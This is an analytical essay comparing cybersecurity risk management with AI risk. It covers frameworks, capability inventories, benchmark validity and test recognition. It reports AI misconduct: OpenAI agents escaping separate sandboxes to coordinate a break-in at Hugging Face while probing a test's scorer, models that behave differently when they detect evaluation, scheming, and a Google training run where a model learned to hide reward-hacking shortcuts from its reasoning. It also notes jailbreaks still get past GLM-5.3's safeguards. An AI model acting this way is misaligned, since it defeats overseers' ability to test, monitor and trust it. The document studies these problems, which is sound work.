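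If open models remained six to seven months behind closed ones, an open model with Astra's hacking ability would appear around March or April 2027. It might take longer, because the latest closed models have made unusually large advances. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, while the Chinese open model Kimi K3 scored 32% when CAISI tested it, though CAISI may have run the test differently from the organisation that tested Astra.

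Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques still got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers were writing for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but anyone with the weights can repeat the GLM tests.

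GLM-5.3 can also help attackers use a software repair against people who have not yet received it. Developers of open-source programs often publish a repair in their code before users receive the update. *Open-weight models* reports that Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Software makers can reduce the danger by shortening the delay, but that leaves them less time to check that an update works, and a faulty update can cause widespread outages, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

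None of this has yet produced a catastrophe. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would speed up existing trouble without creating a new level of danger. After a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October, Lambert largely stood by this view but admitted to being nervous about it. A flaw is only one step in an attack, and someone who wants to use the Firefox attack still has to get people to visit the right website and then do something with the stolen files. A few months without a catastrophe are reassuring about the open models that existed at the time, but are weaker evidence about those that might exist next spring.

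### What NotPetya did

Defenders of the cybersecurity pattern can reply that their field has also had catastrophes and that organisations recovered from them. The standard example is NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in June 2017. They hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used to file taxes. Once inside a network, it spread between machines using stolen passwords and EternalBlue, an attack tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not get their files back.

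Within hours, NotPetya had spread far beyond Ukraine through the networks of multinational companies, and it even hit companies in Russia. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. The drug maker Merck lost so much production that it had to borrow doses of its own HPV vaccine from a US government stockpile. The shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, and the attack cost it up to $300 million, including lost business. Maersk had backups of most of its data, but it lost every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

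The CSF was meant for attacks on this scale, not just the theft of passwords and credit card numbers. President Obama ordered its creation in 2013 to protect critical infrastructure, which the order defined as systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order also required officials to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects.

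NotPetya also had two of the properties that make AI catastrophes hard to manage. Its creators couldn't recall it, and no victim could stop it outside their own network. The leak of EternalBlue was as permanent as the release of a model's weights. But Microsoft had patched the underlying flaw three months before NotPetya appeared, and EternalBlue didn't work on computers that had installed the patch. Some of those computers were still infected because NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords, which the patch didn't protect against.

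A capable open model is harder to make obsolete, because attackers can use it to look for another flaw after defenders fix the last one. Defenders can use the same model to look for flaws first, so recovery is harder but still possible. An AI agent that adapts during an attack would make recovery harder still. NotPetya kept using the methods built into it, whereas OpenAI's agents had a new message board the day after the company resumed its tests.

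Even for very large cyberattacks, the difference seems to be one of degree. Computers are replaceable, and Maersk still had its ships, ports and employees. The comparison would be weaker for an attack that shut down electricity, communications and hospitals in many countries at once, because each victim would need help from others that were also in trouble.

The CSF's assumption that an organisation can respond and recover does not hold for an engineered epidemic or a permanent loss of control. Maersk could wipe a computer and reinstall its software, but people who die in an epidemic cannot be restored. A vaccine resembles a software patch, except that it can take months to develop and more months to distribute. Permanent loss of control is even less like a cybersecurity incident, because the people who would have to respond would no longer be in charge.

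### Deciding before release

The European Union has moved the most important decision to an earlier stage. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers must always consider four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs the code must set criteria in advance for the risks it will accept, with a safety margin, and must judge a model's risks acceptable before it goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. If the risks aren't acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back.

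For systemic risks, the code therefore rules out the regional bank's option of adding its untested backups to an action plan and staying open. It is also stricter than the AI RMF's sentence about ceasing development, which doesn't require anyone to show that a risk is acceptable before proceeding.

The code still lets developers write their own acceptance criteria, although signatories have to supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act behind the code is binding. The code also lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the possible responses to unacceptable risk, which works when the model is on the developer's own servers. Once the weights are public, a recall can remove little more than the official download, so developers have to make the right decision about publishing them the first time.

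The code still includes incident response. Developers must report serious incidents to the authorities, within two days if a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This makes sense because most incidents, even with very capable models, will be survivable, and some will be warnings. An airline can learn from a near collision between two planes. Similarly, the Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, but OpenAI learned from it that agents in separate sandboxes could work together. Stelling and colleagues raise an exception, which is a model that hides what it can do. If it behaved well until it had a chance to do lasting damage, there might be no near miss to study.

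Much of the CSF therefore remains useful for catastrophic harm, but more of the work has to happen beforehand. A developer can decide who has the power to stop a release (Govern), record where every copy of the weights is (Identify) and protect those copies from theft (Protect). It may also notice a user's first dangerous questions weeks before an attack (Detect). Even after an attack has begun, a developer that runs the model itself can limit the damage (Respond). For example, health officials might learn which pathogen to look for from its records of the attackers' conversations. A developer that had published the weights would have no such records, because it never sees what people do with their copies.

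## Does AI change too fast for inventories and periodic assessment?

A developer can't decide before release whether a model is safe unless it knows what the model can do. AI changes fast, and some critics of the cybersecurity pattern think this makes any assessment out of date before anyone uses it. But security teams learned long ago to cope with fast change by checking more often. They have less experience with a system whose abilities nobody has listed, and checking more often doesn't produce that list.

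### What an inventory records

Inventories under the CSF's Identify function let staff act on new information, because an organisation also records each item's importance, known vulnerabilities and usually its owner. When a software maker announces a flaw in one version of a program, a bank with a good inventory can look up which of its servers run that version, who maintains them and which to fix first.

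The table compares two entries that a bank might write.

| | Payment server | AI model that answers customers' emails |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Make, operating system and version | Supplier, exact version, and any training or instructions the bank has added |
| Who owns it? | The payments team | The customer service team |
| What can it reach? | Customer accounts and other banks' systems | The mailbox, customer records and a refund tool |
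| What are its known flaws? | Those in public databases for that version | Known errors, and published jailbreaks that may or may not work on this version |
| What can it do? | What the manual describes | What tests have found so far |

The bank can fill in most of the model's entry with a little extra work, but the last line is difficult. A payment server does what its designers planned, apart from its flaws, whereas a language model's developer trains it on an enormous amount of text and then has to test it to find out whether it can translate Welsh or write malicious software. The bank would want to know whether the model could find a password in one email and use it somewhere else.

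### Eight weeks between models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after publishing the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that pace, a customer that assessed Sol on the day its card came out would see six newer models before its next annual assessment. One interval doesn't establish a trend, but even within that interval, OpenAI rated the newer model higher for hacking ability.

Whether the customer's assessment is out of date depends on what it covered. If the bank keeps using Sol with the same instructions and access, it still has the system it tested. It can test Astra before switching, as it would test a new operating system. Its assessment of outside threats goes out of date faster, because an attacker who gets a stronger model can use it before the bank's next review.

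Outside reviews can take longer than the gap between models. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and METR published it 113 days later, on 5 November. By then Anthropic had issued a system card for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The review came too late to affect what Anthropic did with the July models that summer. It was still useful, because METR's doubts about how Anthropic applied its threshold in July are a reason to look closely at how it applies the threshold to later models.

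### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for such work, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

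The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on this index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). To explain the drop, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the strongest part of the case.

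Suppose a yearly assessment was frequent enough at the old pace. Anthropic would now need one every six months to keep the amount of progress between assessments the same. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x, which would mean an assessment about every nine months or every four months. A company with Anthropic's resources could manage any of these schedules.

The pace may not stay at double, though. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much more productive researchers' labour would have to be. Models improve through both better methods and more computing power, so if computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding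 better methods takes both labour and computing power to test ideas. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²). Cotra thinks the present figure may be about ten, because the easiest discoveries are gone. If better models then speed up the next round of research even more, Anthropic would have to keep shortening its assessment cycle. The calculation is rough, and a shortage of computing power could slow progress.

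Evidence from outside Anthropic also points to acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several curves to past results on four measures of ability and tests how well each predicts results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, apparently caused by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. An organisation that had scheduled its assessments by the older trend would have done them too rarely.

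Outsiders can't see much of this acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased Anthropic models are included. A regulator who compiled an inventory of AI models from companies' websites would therefore miss some of the most capable ones. For example, OpenAI had no public product page for the research model that played the main part in the attack on Hugging Face.

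### Security's move to continuous monitoring

Defenders of the cybersecurity pattern can reply that their field doesn't rely on a yearly check. Since 2002, US law has required federal agencies to assess their security controls as often as the risk calls for, and at least once a year.

*Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011) gives NIST's detailed advice on checking systems more often. It explains that an official who first approves a system relies on evidence from one point in time, but the system and its surroundings keep changing. It recommends keeping the evidence current and adjusting the safeguards as new threats appear, so that the official can reconsider the approval whenever the evidence changes.

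Dempsey and colleagues use "continuous" to mean often enough to support decisions about risk, and they consider it impractical to check every part of every control all the time. An agency might check daily whether its computers have the latest updates, which software can do automatically, and review its staff training once a year. It can examine a sample instead of everything, and it should change the schedule after an incident. The inventory is part of the same process. NIST's *Continuous Monitoring of Information Security* (2011) lists up-to-date information on all of an organisation's IT assets among the things monitoring should provide.

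AI has since made security itself faster. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, though SC Media UK knew of no mass attacks.

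Annual assessments, or even monthly ones, are far too infrequent when a company has only five days. But a company that knew which of its servers ran PHP could repair them that afternoon. Fast change made the inventory more valuable, because there was no time to search for forgotten servers.

NIST is trying to speed up the public half of this process. Its National Vulnerability Database takes in records of newly announced flaws within about an hour, and analysts then add each flaw's severity and the versions it affects. In August 2026, NIST asked for advice on modernising the database. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST said "periodic scanning, static prioritization, and manual remediation" were becoming inadequate and that it wants a continuous, automated system. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Poireault that AI is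 good at finding obscure flaws, but that he would not yet trust it to repair critical systems without a person involved. If Reguly is right, finding flaws will speed up sooner than fixing them, and organisations will have more known flaws that they haven't repaired.

Continuous monitoring would deal with many of the changes in AI that NIST listed in 2023. A bank could compare its fraud detector's alarms with confirmed frauds every week and notice drift long before an annual review. But Dempsey and colleagues describe monitoring as collecting information for measures that an organisation has chosen in advance. This works for false alarms, which the bank already knows to check, but it can't cover an ability that nobody has imagined.

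### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. NIST said the proof supports continually monitoring and updating AI systems instead of taking a "one and done" approach to security. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of mathematical rules is enough to prove every true statement.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers an organisation with a fixed policy on which prompts its AI system should block. A checker is a program that confirms a statement when it receives a valid proof of it. The main theorem holds that for any checker, there is a true statement about the forbidden prompts that it can't confirm. The argument has four steps:

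1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a harmful prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence.
2. Pick a large number, *n*. Only a finite number of computer programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. Some forbidden prompts are therefore so complicated that every program that prints them is longer than *n* bits.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm this fact about some particular prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms one, and prints that prompt.
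4. The search program would be short. Apart from a fixed set of instructions, it has to contain only the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits if *n* is a million. For a large enough *n*, a program shorter than *n* bits would print a prompt that no program so short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't confirm the fact about any prompt.

The four steps don't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrails. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. A filter that blocked every prompt would let no harmful ones through, though it would be useless. A filter can also enforce a simple rule perfectly, such as a ban on prompts that contain the word "bomb".

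Vassilev's discussion of language is more persuasive. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and no one can tell which from the words alone. People who write filters also can't anticipate every way to disguise a request. Attackers can use poetry, role play or extreme politeness, or approach a forbidden subject gradually over a long conversation.

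*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related result about guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. If some programs show a dangerous behaviour and others don't, no guardrail can block all the programs that show it and only those. A finite blacklist must miss some, because there are infinitely many ways to write the same dangerous program. A company can block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones, which may be sensible for a tool that could damage a power grid.

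Neither result shows how often a company should update its policy. An updated policy is another fixed policy, so Vassilev's theorem still applies, whether the company updates hourly or once a year. The case for frequent updates is economic. Vassilev wants companies to search for new attacks before criminals do, update their guardrails continuously, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds, until a new attack costs more than it is worth. Security teams already work this way, and the advice fits the CSF. But the advice assumes an attacker, so it would not fix the hiring model that learned to prefer men.

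### Abilities that appear suddenly

Researchers have argued for years about whether a new model's abilities can come as a complete surprise. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, while the version with 13 billion parameters did much better. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have predicted that the larger one would also score close to zero.

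Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) challenged this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for nearly right answers. When they scored arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sudden jump became a steady improvement.

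A simple calculation shows how the scoring can produce a jump. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with the same probability, independently of the others. The whole answer is right only if all five digits are. The last column applies the same reasoning to a 32-step task.

| Success on each digit or step | Whole five-digit answer right | All 32 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Almost 0% |
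| 70% | 17% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 19% |
| 99% | 95% | 72% |

Later work supported parts of both views. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even with scoring that gave partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave weaker models extra training on a task and used the results to estimate when stronger models would manage it without that training. In some cases they could look ahead to models trained with four times as much computing power. This method can give developers some warning, but they have to choose the task first.

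The jump can matter for risk management even if the scoring method causes it, because an attacker who completes only part of an attack may also gain nothing. AISI tested hacking ability on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over. A model whose success rate on each step improved from 90% to 99% would look only slightly better on a test of single steps, but its chance of completing all 32 would rise from 3% to 72%. These numbers are only an illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and an attacker can often retry one that fails. Even so, a bank should worry about the score for the whole attack rather than the scores for single steps.

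Average scores can also hide sudden gains on individual tasks. An index of a hundred tasks may rise smoothly even if each task goes abruptly from failure to success, because the jumps happen at different times. A developer could then predict the next model's average quite well without knowing whether that model will be the first to break into a well-defended network.

Sometimes a developer can't say where a model's abilities end even after testing it. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had trouble putting an upper limit on what it could do. Even assuming the tests measured the right thing, an accurate inventory entry could have given only a minimum level of capability.

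### A model that stays the same

If developers stopped improving their models tomorrow, organisations could catch up with their assessments within a year or two, but their lists of the models' abilities would still be incomplete.

An inventory can misstate what a model can do even when the model hasn't changed. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised an existing OpenAI model's accuracy on one set from 17.7% to 78.7%, without any retraining. A company that had recorded the model as bad at arithmetic would have been wrong from the start, and monthly tests with the old wording would have repeated the mistake. Giving a model a new tool, or other agents to work with, can have a similar effect.

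Software inventories are incomplete as well. The PHP flaws were in the code before anyone found them, so no company had them on its list. The CSF allows for this by having organisations record the flaws they know about and add safeguards, such as limits on access, against the ones they don't. But once researchers found the PHP flaws, the developers could remove them without taking away anything customers wanted. A customer can use a model's skill at finding flaws to repair a program, and a criminal can use the same skill to attack one. The developer can restrict who uses the skill, but it may not be able to remove the dangerous part.

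The pace of AI change therefore calls for more frequent scheduled checks, as well as checks triggered by specific changes. Naver's testing schedule already combines both kinds. A bank could retest its email model whenever the supplier changes the version, the bank adds a tool, or someone publishes a new way to draw more capability from the model.

The bank can't list abilities nobody knows about, but it can record which abilities it tested, on what date and with which tools, and which ones it didn't test. It can also rely more on the part of the inventory it can complete. It will never have a full list of what the model could do with a refund tool, but it knows the tool exists and can cap each customer's refunds at $50, whichever model it uses next month.

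## Is AI risk harder to measure than security?

A bank can record which of its email model's abilities it has tested, but the record is only as good as the tests. Critics of the cybersecurity pattern are right that AI lacks mature measurement, but they often overestimate how mature it is in security. Security teams can check whether many individual safeguards work, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how much risk those safeguards remove. AI developers have the same problem. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem security teams rarely face.

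### What AI benchmarks measure

Developers and regulators judge AI models largely by benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what its designers wanted to measure. A driving theory exam, for example, is a valid test of whether people know the rules of the road but a poor test of whether they can park.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how carefully researchers deal with this. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, the latest from 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then sorted those by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

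The experts found a weakness in nearly every paper. Of the 445 papers, 78% defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions covered concepts that people define in conflicting ways, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often couldn't tell whether a model was better or had scored higher by chance. About half of the papers (53%) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid.

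Some flaws in AI benchmarks are easy to miss. Students who take the AIME, an American mathematics exam, can't use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model that does well on those questions may still fail with larger numbers. GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, has been public for years. Models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data.

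The review by Bean and colleagues is itself limited, since experts agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper. It also covered only conference papers, so it left out many tests that AI companies design for themselves, including some used to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

### A bias test that measures reasoning

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested the validity of benchmarks by experiment. The researchers, from the University of Michigan, Stanford and several other institutions, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and ranked the models on each. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models more similarly than two that measure different things.

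Many benchmarks failed this check. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject, such as bias, often ranked models quite differently. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks ranked models so similarly that both may measure a single general ability. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, whether two benchmarks both used an AI model to score answers predicted how closely their rankings agreed better than whether they covered the same subject.

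The clearest failure is in BBQ, a bias benchmark. One item reads: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased, but it may also just be bad at recognizing unanswerable questions. The hypothetical results below, for 100 such questions, show how this ambiguity can mislead a buyer.

| | Model A | Model B |
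|---|---|---|
| Says that nobody can tell | 60 | 80 |
| Picks the person who fits the stereotype | 20 | 20 |
| Picks the other person | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |

Models A and B give the stereotyped answer equally often, but A's mistakes are evenly split, while all of B's follow the stereotype. A is worse at reasoning and shows no bias. A company that compared accuracy would still choose B as the less biased model. In the real data, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. BBQ also has a bias score that would distinguish A from B, but developers report it less often than accuracy, which is often the only bias result they publish with a new commercial model.

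Another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, may give more knowledgeable models worse scores. It gives a model a person's age, education, race, sex and other details, has the model predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year, and compares the predictions across groups. A model with more knowledge of actual pay inequality may produce a larger gap between groups, and so look less fair.

Desai and colleagues allow that benchmarks may disagree without being faulty, since a safety concept may have several parts. A model could, for example, treat women fairly but old people unfairly. Some benchmarks also passed their test. OR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, agreed far more closely with other benchmarks of the same behavior than with any benchmark of ability.

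The bias results are of limited use to the engineering company that wants to know whether its supplier's model will treat female applicants fairly. It could get a better answer by giving the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. This test is narrower, but the company would know what it measured.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a backup, which restores data the same way whether or not an auditor is watching, a language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. It may detect this because the company in the test scenario doesn't exist, or because the user's request is suspiciously tidy.

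*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) explains that the resulting error can go in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks people are checking, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. It may also hide an ability, or cheat to appear to have one. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face knew they were taking a test, and it seems they were looking for clues about its scorer.

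In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine frontier models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. According to Li and colleagues, the highest score in Needham's study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

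Li and colleagues, including two researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would likely harm anyone in the real world. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

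This measurement also has a validity problem, because it partly captures how models react to writing style as well as whether they recognise tests. All the models tended to judge that transcripts written by Claude models came from real use. When six models each rated transcripts written by all six, the writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in ratings. The researchers developed a partial correction.

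The scores also measure only how well models recognise a test when asked directly, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted or act on their conclusion. Li and colleagues cite some evidence on both. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test 20% of the time early in training and 80% later. When other researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the models' behaviour on safety tests changed, so recognition affects the results in at least some models.

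### The comparison with malware

Security analysts face a similar problem. They often run a suspicious program in an isolated environment to see what it does. Some malware checks for signs of such an environment, like a computer that nobody seems to have used, and does nothing harmful if it finds them. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got a reply. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted much of the outbreak by registering the address, thought this was a clumsy check for an analyst's environment, because many of those environments answer requests to any address.

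The comparison is partly fair, because malware analysts and AI testers both have to make their tests look real. But a person wrote WannaCry's check, and an analyst could find it in the code and remove it. Code written to evade analysis is also a reason to suspect the program. A language model recognises tests through the same skill at reading context that makes it useful, so its developer can't simply delete that skill, and a model that has it may have no bad intentions. An analyst can also discard any program that looks dangerous, whereas an AI developer wants to release the model.

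Employees are a closer match for AI models. A clerk may follow every rule on the day the auditors visit and ignore some of them for the rest of the year. Companies deal with this through surprise checks and permanent records of what employees do. AI developers can use both methods, but before a release they have weeks of records at most, and none from real customers.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic by starting from real conversations. In one OpenAI technique, they remove the last reply from a real conversation and have the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original writer's style remained even when they regenerated as many as nine messages. Researchers who can see inside a model can look directly for signals that it has recognized a test, but outside evaluators usually can't do this with commercial models.

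### When written reasoning stops being evidence

Developers read models' written reasoning for signs of cheating, but models don't always write down what influenced them, so the reasoning may not reveal when a model has recognized a test. Developers can also make this reasoning less reliable as evidence, as a training mistake at Google shows.

Google used a penalty to discourage a model from taking shortcuts to a high score. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

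Suppose the run began with 100 shortcuts, 11 of them unmentioned. If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned, so silent cheating would have roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating. However, the evidence is a single comparison, and neither the penalised run nor its model went into a product. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

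People can spoil a security measurement in the same way. If a company pays its security team a bonus for every month without a reported incident, the team may report fewer incidents. But the company would still have its network logs, which the bonus doesn't affect. A model's reasoning is a record of its behaviour, but training also shapes that reasoning, so developers have to keep training from making the record less accurate.

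They may also lack a test for the problem when they need it. Cheng notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for that ability did not yet exist.

### Security scores that change with the scorer

Security's best-known measurement is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether the victim has to do something first. A formula turns the answers into a score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High, and scores from 9.0 to 10 count as Critical.

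Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS to score four flaws each. About 70% classed a flaw in Google Chrome as a network attack and 30% as a local one. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose local and 40% network. The two are easy to confuse because a victim may download a malicious file from the internet and then open it on their own computer. The official guidance classes the Chrome flaw as a network attack and the Acrobat flaw as local, but 30% of the participants had never read the documentation.

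An analyst's answer to one question can change how quickly a flaw is repaired. For example, an easily exploited flaw might give an attacker full control of a program without a password or any help from the victim. The formula scores this flaw 9.8 (Critical) if the attack comes over a network and 8.4 (High) if it is local. A bank that repairs Critical flaws within a week and High ones within a month could leave its systems exposed for three extra weeks if the analyst answers "local" rather than "network".

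When 59 of the analysts scored the same flaws again nine months later, 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Of the original participants, 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still called it useful. Both views may be right, since a rough ranking is better than none when a company has thousands of flaws to repair.

CVSS also has a validity problem much like BBQ's. FIRST, the organisation that maintains it, warns that it measures severity and should not be used to measure risk, but companies often use it that way anyway. A severe flaw on a computer with no network connection may pose little risk, while a moderate one in a medical device could kill someone. Good evidence therefore supports Khlaaf's complaint that security scores are subjective, even before anyone applies them to AI.

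### Why nobody can prove that a system is secure

Flawed scoring is only part of why security is hard to measure. In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel surveyed nearly three decades of attempts to quantify the security of whole systems. Researchers had borrowed methods from economics and reliability engineering, but few had compared their results with what happened to real systems. A company might calculate that a new safeguard had cut its risk by 30%, but Verendel found little evidence that such figures predicted fewer break-ins. Companies now have more data on losses, which helps those that estimate risk in money, but attackers still change their methods after the data are collected.

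Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that although a successful attack proves a system is insecure, no observation can prove that one is secure, because the next attack may succeed. Suppose an expert says that a company can't be secure unless its staff change their passwords every 90 days. Refuting this would require finding a company that is secure without the rule, and nobody can establish that any company is secure. If a company drops the rule and suffers no attack, the expert can say it was lucky. Herley concludes that security advice tends to accumulate, since a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can show that an old one was unnecessary.

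People do sometimes drop a security measure. In 2017 NIST stopped recommending routine password changes, partly because people tended to respond with predictable variations on the old password. It was enough to show that the rule burdened users and often failed to produce stronger passwords. Researchers can test narrow claims like these even if they can't prove that a company is secure.

Herley's argument applies to AI with little change. A successful jailbreak proves that a model's safeguards can fail, but even after a thousand failed attempts, the next might work. A developer who says that a model needs a particular safeguard is as hard to refute as the password expert.

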